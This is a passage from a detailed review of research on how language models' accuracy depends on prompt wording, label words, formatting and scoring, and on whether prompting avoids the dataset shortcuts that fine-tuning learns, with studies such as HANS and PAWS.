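However, the label words could outweigh the instruction. T0 learned much faster when the template described the task as checking whether the paragraph started with "the" and the answers were "yes" and "no" than when it correctly described NLI and the answers were "cat" and "dog". A person would find the second version easy after a few examples. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults learned to match arbitrary shapes to larger and smaller quantities with 60% accuracy within 18 trials, without verbal instructions. With arbitrary label words, the models they tested often struggled to reach 60% after training on 64 examples. The comparison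 is loose, since judging which of two groups is larger is far easier than NLI.

These label-word results come from fine-tuned models, and the largest that the paper discusses had 3 billion parameters. The results may not apply to the full-sized GPT-3, which performed well with numbers as labels in Pan and colleagues' tests, though such labels were harder to learn in NLI.

Models also learned more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" or "good" and "bad" than with "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick consider this oversensitive because the words have similar meanings, but part of the difference may reflect how well each answer fits the question. "Good" is an odd reply to "Is it guaranteed true that...?", so a model trained on ordinary text may give it a low probability.

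GPT-3's answers could change even with capitalization. Webson and Pavlick found that it often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "Yes" a lower probability than "No" for the same item. In such cases, whether GPT-3 was marked correct depended on which pair the researcher compared.

### Did the models fail to understand?

Webson and Pavlick expect people who understand instructions to do better with proper instructions than with misleading ones, irrelevant ones or none. Most of the models did not show this pattern, so the researchers doubt that models understand prompts as people do. They do not treat good accuracy with proper instructions as evidence of understanding, because the models were also accurate with instructions that made no sense.

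They consider two other explanations. One is that a model might understand the instruction perfectly but be so bad at NLI that it scores the same with any instruction. They accept that this could explain the zero-shot results of models without instruction tuning, so they mostly used models that had learned from examples and reached a reasonable accuracy. This is a good answer for T0 but a weaker one for GPT-3, whose accuracy was only in the low to mid 60s.

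A variant of this objection is that no model really does NLI. If they all rely on cues such as word overlap, a description of the task would not help them. The researchers reply that, in preliminary experiments, their models transferred reasonably well to HANS, the challenge set on which the overlap cue fails, so the models cannot have relied on such cues alone.

The other explanation is a lack of compliance, in which the models understood the instructions but ignored them. Webson and Pavlick respond that a model that ignored its template would do equally well with every category of template, yet some categories did consistently worse. This rules out the possibility that the models ignored the template entirely, but they could still have responded to its form and ignored its meaning. The effect of punctuation suggests that some of the differences came from form.

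They also considered whether the models might be using superficial cues in the examples because this is easier than following the instruction. Each model saw the same examples with every template, so cues in the examples could not by themselves produce a difference between templates. But they acknowledged that a template might affect which cues a model picks up, and left this question open.

### How people responded to the same instructions

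The argument depends on how people would behave, which the 2021 study assumed without testing. Webson and Pavlick later tested this assumption with two colleagues in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo et al., 2023). They gave 22 lightly edited versions of the templates to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They received 597 responses and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly.

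Each person first answered one test item, with no examples or feedback, so that the instruction was the only explanation of the task. They then answered control questions that checked whether they could do the tasks involved.

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the instructed task and NLI had opposite answers. In one item, the passage says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The instruction asks whether the passage and the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck" have many similar words. The answer is "yes", but the answer for NLI is "no", so each response shows which task the person did. The 2021 experiments showed this less clearly because the two tasks often had the same answer.

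People followed misleading instructions, as the 2021 study had assumed. But they ignored irrelevant ones and did NLI anyway, and their results varied less between templates than the models' did. The table gives the percentage of answers correct for NLI with one instruction of each kind. A low score in the second row means the instruction was followed.

| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
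|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark about Middle English | 79 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 75 |
| "Does that have the same meaning as...?" | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Flan-T5 is also an instruction-tuned version of T5, but unlike T0++, it was trained on NLI. Across all the misleading instructions, T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI regardless of the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved most like people, but its results varied a lot between instructions, and it never followed the instruction on the paraphrase question in the table. Each misleading instruction had only five sentence pairs, so the figures for single instructions are rough.

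This undermines half of the 2021 argument. People also do well with irrelevant instructions, so doing well with them cannot be a sign of failing to understand. Webson and colleagues withdrew the criticism and now think this tendency is "likely more a feature than a bug".

When the prompt clearly asked for something other than a familiar task, people did what it asked, but most of the models did the familiar task even though the wording ruled it out. These models were therefore treating the prompt's form as a superficial cue.

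The researchers caution that NLI may be an unusually natural task to assume when people see two sentences and a yes-or-no choice, so people might not default to other tasks as readily. Their main experiment was zero-shot, so it does not show what people would do after seeing 16 answers that contradict the instruction. GPT-4's results suggest that models were getting better at this by 2023, but no one appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2026.

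### Changes of format

Researchers can also change a prompt's format without changing its meaning. Zhao and colleagues tried 15 formats for SST-2 film reviews with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed across formats. The formats included questions and answers, conversations, and text resembling web pages. Some formats had higher average accuracy than others, but accuracy still varied a lot with the demonstrations in every format.

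Contextual calibration raised both the average and the worst accuracy across the 15 formats and brought the scores closer together. This suggests that some formats did badly because they made the model favour one answer. But several formats also used different label words, so the experiment does not separate the effect of layout from that of the label words.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of each prompt the same and changed only the layout: the punctuation and spacing around field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the use of capitals, and how options were numbered. They tested 53 tasks with one or five demonstrations, always in the same order. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst.

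The median spread was 7.5 points across several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, open models from 2023. Chance would produce some of this spread even if all formats were equally good. If ten equally good formats were each tested on a separate sample of 1,000 items, the best and worst would typically differ by four or five points. The formats in this study shared the same items, so chance should account for less than that. Chance cannot explain the largest spreads, which reached 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

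Even a single change could have a large effect:

| Worse format | Better format | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| passage:*text* answer:*text* | passage *text* answer *text* | Colons replaced by spaces | 4.3% → 82.6% |
| Passage::*text* Answer::*text* | Passage:: *text* Answer:: *text* | Spaces added | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| Sentence[I], Sentence[II] | Sentence[A], Sentence[B] | Numerals replaced by letters | 36.0% → 61.4% |
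| COMMENT: *text* ANSWER: *text* | comment: *text* answer: *text* | Capitals removed | 61.4% → 71.4% |

The first task is to sort short passages by the type of stereotype they involve, which can be about gender, profession, race or religion. A score of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that nearly always chose a rare category could score that low, so the format may have changed which label the model chose most often without affecting how well it understood the passages.

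Sclar and colleagues chose these cases because the effects were large, but only 11% of single changes moved accuracy by five points or more. When the researchers made two changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the scores were random. So when one change to a format helps, there is little reason to expect another change in the same direction to help too.

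Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to format. With one demonstration and 320 formats per task, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, but its spread reached 56 points on one task. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 7.5, because testing more formats tends to widen the spread.

Format could even change which of two models looked better. When the 13- or 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points with one format, it lost by at least two points with another format 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of accuracy over several formats when comparing models.

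### How form can matter more than meaning

When the answer depends on which of two label words has the higher probability, a model can ignore what an instruction says and still give worse answers because of a colon. The model may infer the task from the demonstrations or the general look of the prompt, so the instruction adds little. But a change in format can make one label word more likely for every item.

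In a hypothetical NLI test, half of the pairs are entailments. With a proper instruction, the model gives "yes" odds of 2 to 1 when the hypothesis follows and 1 to 2 when it does not. An irrelevant sentence multiplies the odds by 1.1, and a new punctuation mark multiplies them by 3:

| Prompt | Odds of "yes", hypothesis follows | Odds of "yes", it does not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper instruction | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 100% |
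| Irrelevant sentence | 2.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 100% |
| New punctuation | 6 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 50% |

With the new punctuation, the model answers "yes" for every pair, although it distinguishes the two kinds as well as before. Accuracy therefore makes the model seem unaffected by the instruction and unable to handle the punctuation, but both impressions are weak evidence of what it understood.

The gains from calibration in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are some evidence for such shifts. Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use LLaMA-2-7B's internal state to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed. The format evidently affected that state consistently across inputs. Tasks on which formats were easier to tell apart tended to have larger spreads, although the correlation was moderate.

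Formatting such as capitals, colons and line breaks also helps a language model predict what comes next in ordinary text. For example, a form filled in with capitals will probably continue in capitals. Relying on these cues can make the model give "Positive" a lower probability for reasons unrelated to the review.

### Does scoring exaggerate the problem?

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could come from how researchers read a model's answer, if they look only at the probabilities of a few label words. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model is about to write "The answer is A". It gives "The" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.002 and "B" 0.003. A researcher who compares only the letters records the answer as "B". With another template, the model might begin with the letter, and its answer would then count as correct.

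Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates on six sets of questions. They compared the usual scoring methods with one that uses a second language model to check whether the written answer means the same as the correct one.

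The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When scored by the probabilities of the options, Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy that ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. It also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

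On a test of mathematics problems, using the judge made almost no difference. The usual scoring already recognised different ways of writing the same answer, and accuracy hardly varied between templates with either method. This supports Hua and colleagues' claim that good scoring removes much of the variation.

For multiple-choice questions, though, one method compared the model's first-word probabilities, while the other scored its written answer. These models' written answers were much steadier than their first-word probabilities. This does not show that the probabilities misrepresented GPT-3's answers in 2021, because GPT-3 had not been trained to answer questions in full sentences.

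Some sensitivity also remained. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the correlation between the open models' rankings rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. When people marked a sample of the answers, they found that the model got 27% of the questions right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others, even though average accuracy barely changed.

Sclar and colleagues had already found that the scoring method affected how much formatting mattered. When they required the output to begin with the exact answer, 24% of single format changes altered accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% when they ranked the options by probability. Strict matching therefore exaggerated the effect of formatting, but some of it remained with ranking.

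Written answers may not always give a truer picture than probabilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, compared the two scoring methods on the same multiple-choice benchmark. Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% when scored by probabilities to 85.9% when scored on its written answers, while Gemma-4 fell from 86.6% to 45.7%. On another of the audit's tests, switching between no demonstrations, four demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning changed scores by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40. The scoring program read only the last line of each answer, so some of these differences may come from correct answers it missed elsewhere in the text.

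Computer code avoids much of this uncertainty, because a program either passes its tests or does not. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to the text of programming problems and found that splitting words with stray spaces caused near-complete failure. Models copied the spaces into their programs, which then would not run even when the logic was right. But splitting words is a more severe change than using a different separator, and the size of the effect varied between models.

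In other recent studies, the effect of wording depended on the model and the task. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested how well six models predicted reference scores with 58 prompts. The choice of model usually mattered more than the wording. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 each did about equally well with all the prompts, while Gemma3, Llama 4 Scout and Magistral did much better with some than with others. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that paraphrasing sometimes changed how smaller models voted on a motion but rarely affected GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. The models' overall political leanings stayed the same.

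Wording had a larger effect in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which measured how often three small models abandoned their answers when a prompt pressured them. Two people independently wrote six new versions each of the pressure text. On average, the models abandoned their answers less often with the new versions than with the study's standard wording, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. These figures are based on 23 to 37 questions per model, but both writers' versions lowered the rate for every model.

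## Did prompting avoid the shortcuts that fine-tuning learns from datasets?

Prompting only partly avoided these shortcuts. The best prompted model of 2022, a successor to the original GPT-3, was much less prone to some shortcuts than fine-tuned models, though it still relied on others. But it was also far larger than those models. When researchers later prompted and fine-tuned the same models, prompting had no consistent advantage. Prompt-based fine-tuning, which many papers called prompting, did not solve the problem either. Small models trained this way on a few dozen examples relied heavily on word overlap.

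### Fine-tuning on prompts

Utama and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning and after prompt-based fine-tuning on 16 to 512 examples per label. They paired three datasets with challenge sets in which words shared by the two sentences often suggest the wrong answer: MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS, and SNLI with the Scramble Test. PAWS has pairs such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped. In the Scramble Test, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts the same sentence with the man and woman swapped.

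The table shows their results, with the median score across five training sets for the fine-tuned models. The scores are accuracies, except for QQP and PAWS, which use F1. F1 combines the share of duplicates that a model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
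| Prompt-based, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With a new output layer, 512 per label | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning raised every score on the ordinary tests and lowered every score on the challenge tests. Standard fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer, did slightly worse than prompt-based fine-tuning on all six tests, so the prompt format helped a little.

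The drop in average accuracy on HANS is small because a model that always follows the overlap cue scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. But as the training set grew, accuracy rose on the items where the cue gives the right answer and fell on those where it gives the wrong one. On the lexical overlap items, median accuracy reached 100% in the first group and dropped below 10% in the second.

Training on more examples usually means more training steps, so Utama and colleagues varied the two separately. With either 32 or 512 examples per label, accuracy on the misleading items fell early in training and then levelled off. After the same number of steps, the model trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than the one trained on 512. The number of examples therefore seems to matter more than the length of training.

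### Did the zero-shot model ignore the cue?

Utama and colleagues concluded that the zero-shot model relied much less on word overlap and that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pre-training. The evidence is strong for the fine-tuned model but weaker for the zero-shot model.

The zero-shot model scored higher on HANS than on MNLI, but HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS and about 33% on MNLI. The model was 13 points above guessing on HANS and 18 on MNLI, so its higher HANS score doesn't by itself show that it avoided relying on the cue. A model this weak at NLI may not have connected anything, including word overlap, very firmly with the answer "yes".

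The scoring also favoured uncertain predictions on the misleading items. The researchers reduced three answers to two by adding the probabilities of "maybe" and "no" and counting the total as non-entailment. Suppose the model gives "yes" 0.4, "maybe" 0.3 and "no" 0.3. On MNLI its answer is entailment, but on HANS it is non-entailment, by 0.6 to 0.4. Non-entailment is the right answer for every item on which the overlap cue misleads, so the model would be marked correct even if its probabilities didn't reflect who did what to whom.

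A model that always answered "non-entailment" would get all the entailments wrong and score 50%, so a preference for that answer cannot explain the overall score of 62.6%. The zero-shot model could evidently distinguish some entailments from non-entailments, and it did best on the lexical overlap items. Three other templates gave similar scores, between 61% and 62%. Smaller or older models scored closer to chance, at 55–58%, and fell to about 50% after fine-tuning.

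The results on question pairs are less convincing. About 37% of QQP pairs are duplicates, so answering by coin toss would give an F1 of about 42, or higher with other common versions of F1. The zero-shot model scored only 35.4. Its 51.8 on PAWS is therefore poor evidence that it understood the questions well enough to resist a shortcut.

After fine-tuning, the same model scored 82.1 on QQP, so it had learned the ordinary task. But it still scored 29.6 on PAWS, worse than random guessing, as one would expect if it was following the overlap cue.

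Even so, fine-tuning may not have destroyed what the model knew. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives real entailments a probability of 0.99 and misleading pairs 0.90. It labels them all entailments, but a cut-off of 0.95 would separate them. The earlier experiments with contextual calibration found this kind of problem in GPT-3. Utama and colleagues reported accuracy and F1, which don't show whether the model lost this knowledge or only needed a different cut-off.

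### Keeping the weights close to their old values

If fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge, limiting how far it moves the model's parameters, or weights, should help. Utama and colleagues adapted a method called elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training. Measuring which weights mattered requires some of the original training data, so they used a simpler version that treats all weights alike:

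loss = α × (task loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The task loss measures the model's error on the new examples, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. The researchers set λ to 5,000. If 1,000 of RoBERTa-large's 355 million weights each move by 0.001, the squared changes add up to 0.001, and multiplying by λ/2 gives a penalty of 2.5. Guessing evenly among three labels gives a task loss of only about 1.1. The model can therefore make only small changes to its weights while the penalty has much influence.

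That influence fades during training. The factor α rises along an S-shaped curve and passes one half when training is 60% complete, so the later steps give more weight to the new task.

The table compares the penalty with a simpler method, which freezes the lowest 18 of the model's 24 layers during fine-tuning. All figures are in points, for models fine-tuned on 512 examples per label.

| Challenge set | Lost in plain fine-tuning | Regained with penalty | Regained by freezing | Cost of penalty on ordinary test | Cost of freezing on ordinary test |
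|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 7.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| PAWS | 22.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Scramble Test | 14.6 | 5.3 | −4.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The penalty recovered about two thirds of the lost performance on HANS and a third on the other two sets. Performance on the ordinary tests fell only slightly, so the penalty did not work merely by making the model learn less. This supports the idea that the original weights contained something useful. The gain was largest with around 32 examples per label and smaller with more data.

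But a model with the penalty still scored only 60.2% on HANS, ten points above what it would get by always answering "entailment". The penalty preserved most of the model's ability at the task, but that ability was modest to begin with.

### Splitting the test items

Kavumba and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing a model's accuracy on items with and without superficial cues. They distinguished cues visible in the hypothesis alone, such as a negation, from cues that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap.

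To find items with the first kind of cue, they trained copies of RoBERTa on the hypotheses without the premises. Items that most copies classified correctly went into the group with cues, and the rest went into the group without. For the second kind, they used the two halves of HANS. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on prompts, with 16 examples per label, and tested it on each group.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | With helpful cues | Without them | Guessing |
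|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, split by hypothesis cues | 69.5% | 38.6% | 33% |
| SNLI | SNLI, split by hypothesis cues | 82.2% | 67.1% | 33% |
| MNLI | HANS | 98.7% | 7.4% | 50% |
| SNLI | HANS | 91.3% | 31.7% | 50% |

The HANS results are the most convincing because the model did far worse than chance where the cue misleads. The researchers also shuffled the words within the HANS sentences. A model that relied on meaning should then have dropped to chance, but the MNLI-trained model still answered "entailment" about nine times out of ten. A model that follows the cue would behave this way, since shuffling leaves the word overlap intact.

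The SNLI-trained model relied less on overlap than the MNLI-trained model. On misleading lexical overlap items, such as those that swap subject and object, it scored 57.0%, compared with 9.3% for the MNLI-trained model. Shuffling the words lowered its score to 16.7%, so it had used word order to some extent. Its unshuffled score varied widely across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points, but the result suggests that the choice of dataset can matter even with so few examples.

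The split of MNLI by hypothesis cues is hard to trust. Kavumba and colleagues report that RoBERTa got 90.1% of the labels right from the hypotheses alone, compared with about 53% for Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports 89.1% for the same type of RoBERTa model given both the premise and the hypothesis. A model should not do better without the premise than with it, so the 90.1% may be wrong. If it is, the assignment of items to groups is wrong too.

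The SNLI split is more plausible, but its results do not fit the paper's summary that accuracy without cues is often below or only marginally above guessing. On SNLI items without hypothesis cues, the model scored 67.1%, about twice the accuracy of guessing. The method is also biased because RoBERTa was both used to sort the items and tested on them. Items that are difficult for RoBERTa for reasons unrelated to cues are more likely to end up in the group without cues.

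There is some evidence from COPA, where the model chooses the more likely cause or effect, that fine-tuning on very few examples avoids shortcuts. With 32 training examples, the prompt-based model scored 77.7% on items with cues that let a model find the right answer without seeing the question, and 76.8% on items without them. With 100 examples, the scores were 84.6% and 80.0%. The small gap at 100 examples fits Utama and colleagues' finding that reliance on cues grows with the amount of data.

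A second split of COPA, by cues that involve both question and answer, gave a much larger gap of 82.4% to 53.5% with 32 examples. But that split used the shuffled answers described earlier, whose words still contain much of the meaning, so the items in the "cue" group may be the ones that are easy to answer from a few content words.

### How could 48 examples teach a shortcut?

Kavumba and colleagues trained their MNLI model on only 48 examples, 16 for each of the three labels. Pairs with complete word overlap are so rare in MNLI that a random set of 48 would usually include none. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned from these examples that complete overlap signals entailment.

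The model could have learned the shortcut from partial overlap, if the entailed hypotheses repeated more of the premise than the others did. Or it may already have tended to answer "yes" when two sentences looked alike, and a little training made it do so consistently. In that case, the shortcut came partly from pre-training, and using fewer examples would not reliably prevent it, contrary to the original hope for prompting.

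### GPT-3 on the challenge sets

Si and colleagues tested prompting, which leaves a model's parameters fixed, with code-davinci-002. They call this OpenAI model GPT-3, but it was a later version also known as GPT-3.5. They put 16 random demonstrations from MNLI or QQP in the prompt and tested the model on that dataset and its challenge set. For comparison, they used BERT and RoBERTa models with about 350 million parameters, fine-tuned on the full training data.

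| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
| code-davinci-002, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

"Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable" concludes that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, mainly because the prompted model lost less accuracy between the ordinary test and the challenge set. From MNLI, the ordinary test, to HANS, the challenge set, accuracy fell by 2.3 points for the prompted model, code-davinci-002, and by 12.0 points for the fine-tuned model, RoBERTa. But RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on HANS. The drop was smaller for code-davinci-002 because it was less accurate on MNLI.

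The gap is also a poor measure here because the two tests have different numbers of labels. A model that guessed at random on both would get 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so its gap would be −17 points. By this measure, it would be more robust than any of the three models.

The breakdown of the HANS score is more informative:

| Type of overlap | Accuracy where the cue works | Accuracy where it misleads |
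|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% |

On lexical overlap, which includes swapping "the cat" and "the mouse" in a sentence, code-davinci-002 showed no sign of the shortcut. On the other two types, it was 30 and 45 points less accurate where the cue misleads than where it gives the right answer. The model was therefore not free of shortcuts, though it did much better than the fine-tuned BERT of 2019, which nearly always failed on items with misleading cues.

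Si and colleagues think the remaining biases most likely come from pre-training. That seems reasonable, since 16 random MNLI examples would rarely include complete overlap. Some of the constituent items may also be difficult apart from any bias, because answering them requires recognizing that "If the actor slept" does not mean that he did.

### A closer look at PAWS

The difference on PAWS is much larger, at more than 30 points. However, about 72% of the pairs in the version built from QQP are not duplicates. If Si and colleagues used that version, always answering "not a duplicate" would score about 72%, close to the prompted model's 73.7%. Code-davinci-002 probably wasn't doing that, because it also scored 83.5% on QQP, where the same strategy would score 63%. But its PAWS score does not show that it could reliably tell duplicates from non-duplicates.

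The fine-tuned models scored about 40%, far below 50%, so they clearly called many pairs duplicates because the words matched. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, a 2020 paper, had already found PAWS unusually hard for fine-tuned models. It found that pre-training improved accuracy on HANS but not on PAWS.

Other versions of GPT-3 did much worse than code-davinci-002 with the same kind of prompt:

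| Model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion parameters) | 16 | 72.4% | 42.4% |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) | 16 | 40.1% | 32.1% |

Text-davinci-001 did about as badly on PAWS as the fine-tuned BERT, so few-shot prompting was not enough to avoid the shortcut, even with a very large model. Text-curie-001 may instead have called nearly every pair a duplicate, whatever the overlap, since a model that did this for every pair would score about 37% on QQP and 28% on PAWS.

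Adding demonstrations from QQP raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on QQP by 5.3 points and lowered it on PAWS by 6.8. Utama and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they fine-tuned on more data. This is only one comparison, and the extra demonstrations may just have made the model more likely to answer "duplicate". Still, it suggests that prompts can also overfit to one dataset.

Si and colleagues' best evidence for prompting comes from Contrast Sets, in which experts slightly edit test items to change the correct answer. On the original film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% and code-davinci-002 scored 94.1%. After the edits, BERT fell to 84.2% and code-davinci-002 only to 93.6%. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, while code-davinci-002 fell from 85.5% to 80.0%. Because the starting scores were nearly equal, the prompted model's smaller losses can't be explained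 by worse performance on the ordinary task, but they could still be due to its larger size or better pre-training.

### Questions from other sources

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared methods across more than 350 models. They took training examples and demonstrations from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Then they tested the models on 15 other question-answering datasets, with texts such as Amazon reviews, news articles and school textbooks.

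Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better elsewhere too. To allow for this, the researchers measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = score on the other datasets − score expected from the SQuAD result.

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's average score on other datasets and the score expected from its SQuAD result, based on the trend among fully fine-tuned models. If fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD typically average 55 on other datasets, a prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 62 on the others has an effective robustness of 7 points. This is a fairer comparison than the raw gap between the two scores, which can be small simply because a model does badly on SQuAD.

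By this measure, zero-shot and few-shot prompting were clearly more robust than full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, the best fine-tuned model beat the best few-shot prompted model by more than 10 points, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples was in between in robustness. Fine-tuning on a few examples with a new output layer was no more robust than full fine-tuning, so using little data did not by itself make models more robust.

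However, on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results, zero-shot and few-shot prompting gave extra robustness only with two larger models, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT.

For two GPT-type models with about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, effective robustness fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Effective robustness can fall even when a model improves on the other datasets. If a model gains 20 points on SQuAD and 5 elsewhere, but the trend predicts a gain of 12 there, its effective robustness falls by 7. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, accuracy on the challenge sets itself fell.

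These results are also indirect evidence about shortcuts. A model may do worse on Amazon reviews because the vocabulary is unfamiliar, even if it never relied on an accidental pattern in SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues found little effect of size among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, but the largest of these had about 1.5 billion parameters, while their prompted models had up to 175 billion.

### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

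In comparisons like Si and colleagues', the prompted model differs from the fine-tuned one in at least three ways: it is larger, has different pre-training, and is given 16 examples, while the fine-tuned model is trained on hundreds of thousands. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed these differences in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They gave OPT models of seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 examples each, either as demonstrations or for prompt-based fine-tuning. They repeated this with ten sets of examples.

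They also left out MNLI's neutral examples so that MNLI and HANS both had two labels. They used only the lexical overlap items from HANS.

The prompted models scored close to 50% on HANS, except the largest, which averaged 60.5% with demonstrations from RTE and 56.7% with demonstrations from MNLI. Some of the larger fine-tuned models did considerably better. The table gives the accuracy of fine-tuning on HANS minus that of prompting, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The researchers chose the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) by its score on either the original dataset or HANS.

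| Parameters | RTE examples, chosen by RTE score | RTE examples, chosen by HANS score | MNLI examples, chosen by MNLI score | MNLI examples, chosen by HANS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning did better than prompting with each method of choosing the checkpoint. This contradicts the idea that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model depend on overlap. The prompted models' average near 50% does not show that they depended on overlap, because guessing or giving every pair the same answer could also produce it.

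At 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat prompting only when the researchers used HANS itself to choose the checkpoint. Someone with only 16 examples would have no such challenge set, which is the problem Perez and colleagues raised about hidden labelled data. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS examples were enough to recognise the good checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 128 examples. But 50 is still about three times the 16 examples used in this comparison, and choosing a checkpoint this way requires knowing which shortcut to look for.

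The paper's conclusion states that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion parameters on both the original datasets and the challenge sets. The detailed results do not support this for MNLI. When checkpoints were chosen by MNLI score, prompting was 6 points better on MNLI and the two methods tied on HANS. When they were chosen by HANS score, fine-tuning was 10 points better on HANS but 10 points worse on MNLI. The abstract's milder claim, that the two methods generalise similarly, fits these results better.

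The RTE experiment was repeated with Pythia, another family of open models, with checkpoints chosen by RTE score. Fine-tuning scored 2 to 8 points higher than prompting on HANS at four of the five model sizes and tied with it at the other.

### Size and amount of data

The effect of extra training data depended on model size. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on up to 128 examples, the smallest ones improved on the original task but stayed poor on HANS, much as RoBERTa-large had in Utama and colleagues' experiments. The larger models improved on both. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to model size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million parameters.

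The results within the OPT family support this, because those models all had the same training data. But the two studies differ in more than model size. RoBERTa fills in blanks, while OPT predicts the next token. Utama and colleagues also kept the neutral examples and used up to 1,536 examples in total. With that much data, the larger OPT models might have relied more on overlap.

Results varied far more among the prompted models than between prompting and fine-tuning. On the lexical overlap items, code-davinci-002 averaged 92% with MNLI demonstrations, and the 30-billion-parameter OPT averaged 57%. The label sets differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the 35-point gap. The poor result of text-davinci-001 on PAWS shows that size alone cannot explain all such gaps. Pre-training and any later training must matter too, but OpenAI published too little about its models for outsiders to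 separate the causes.

### Results since 2023

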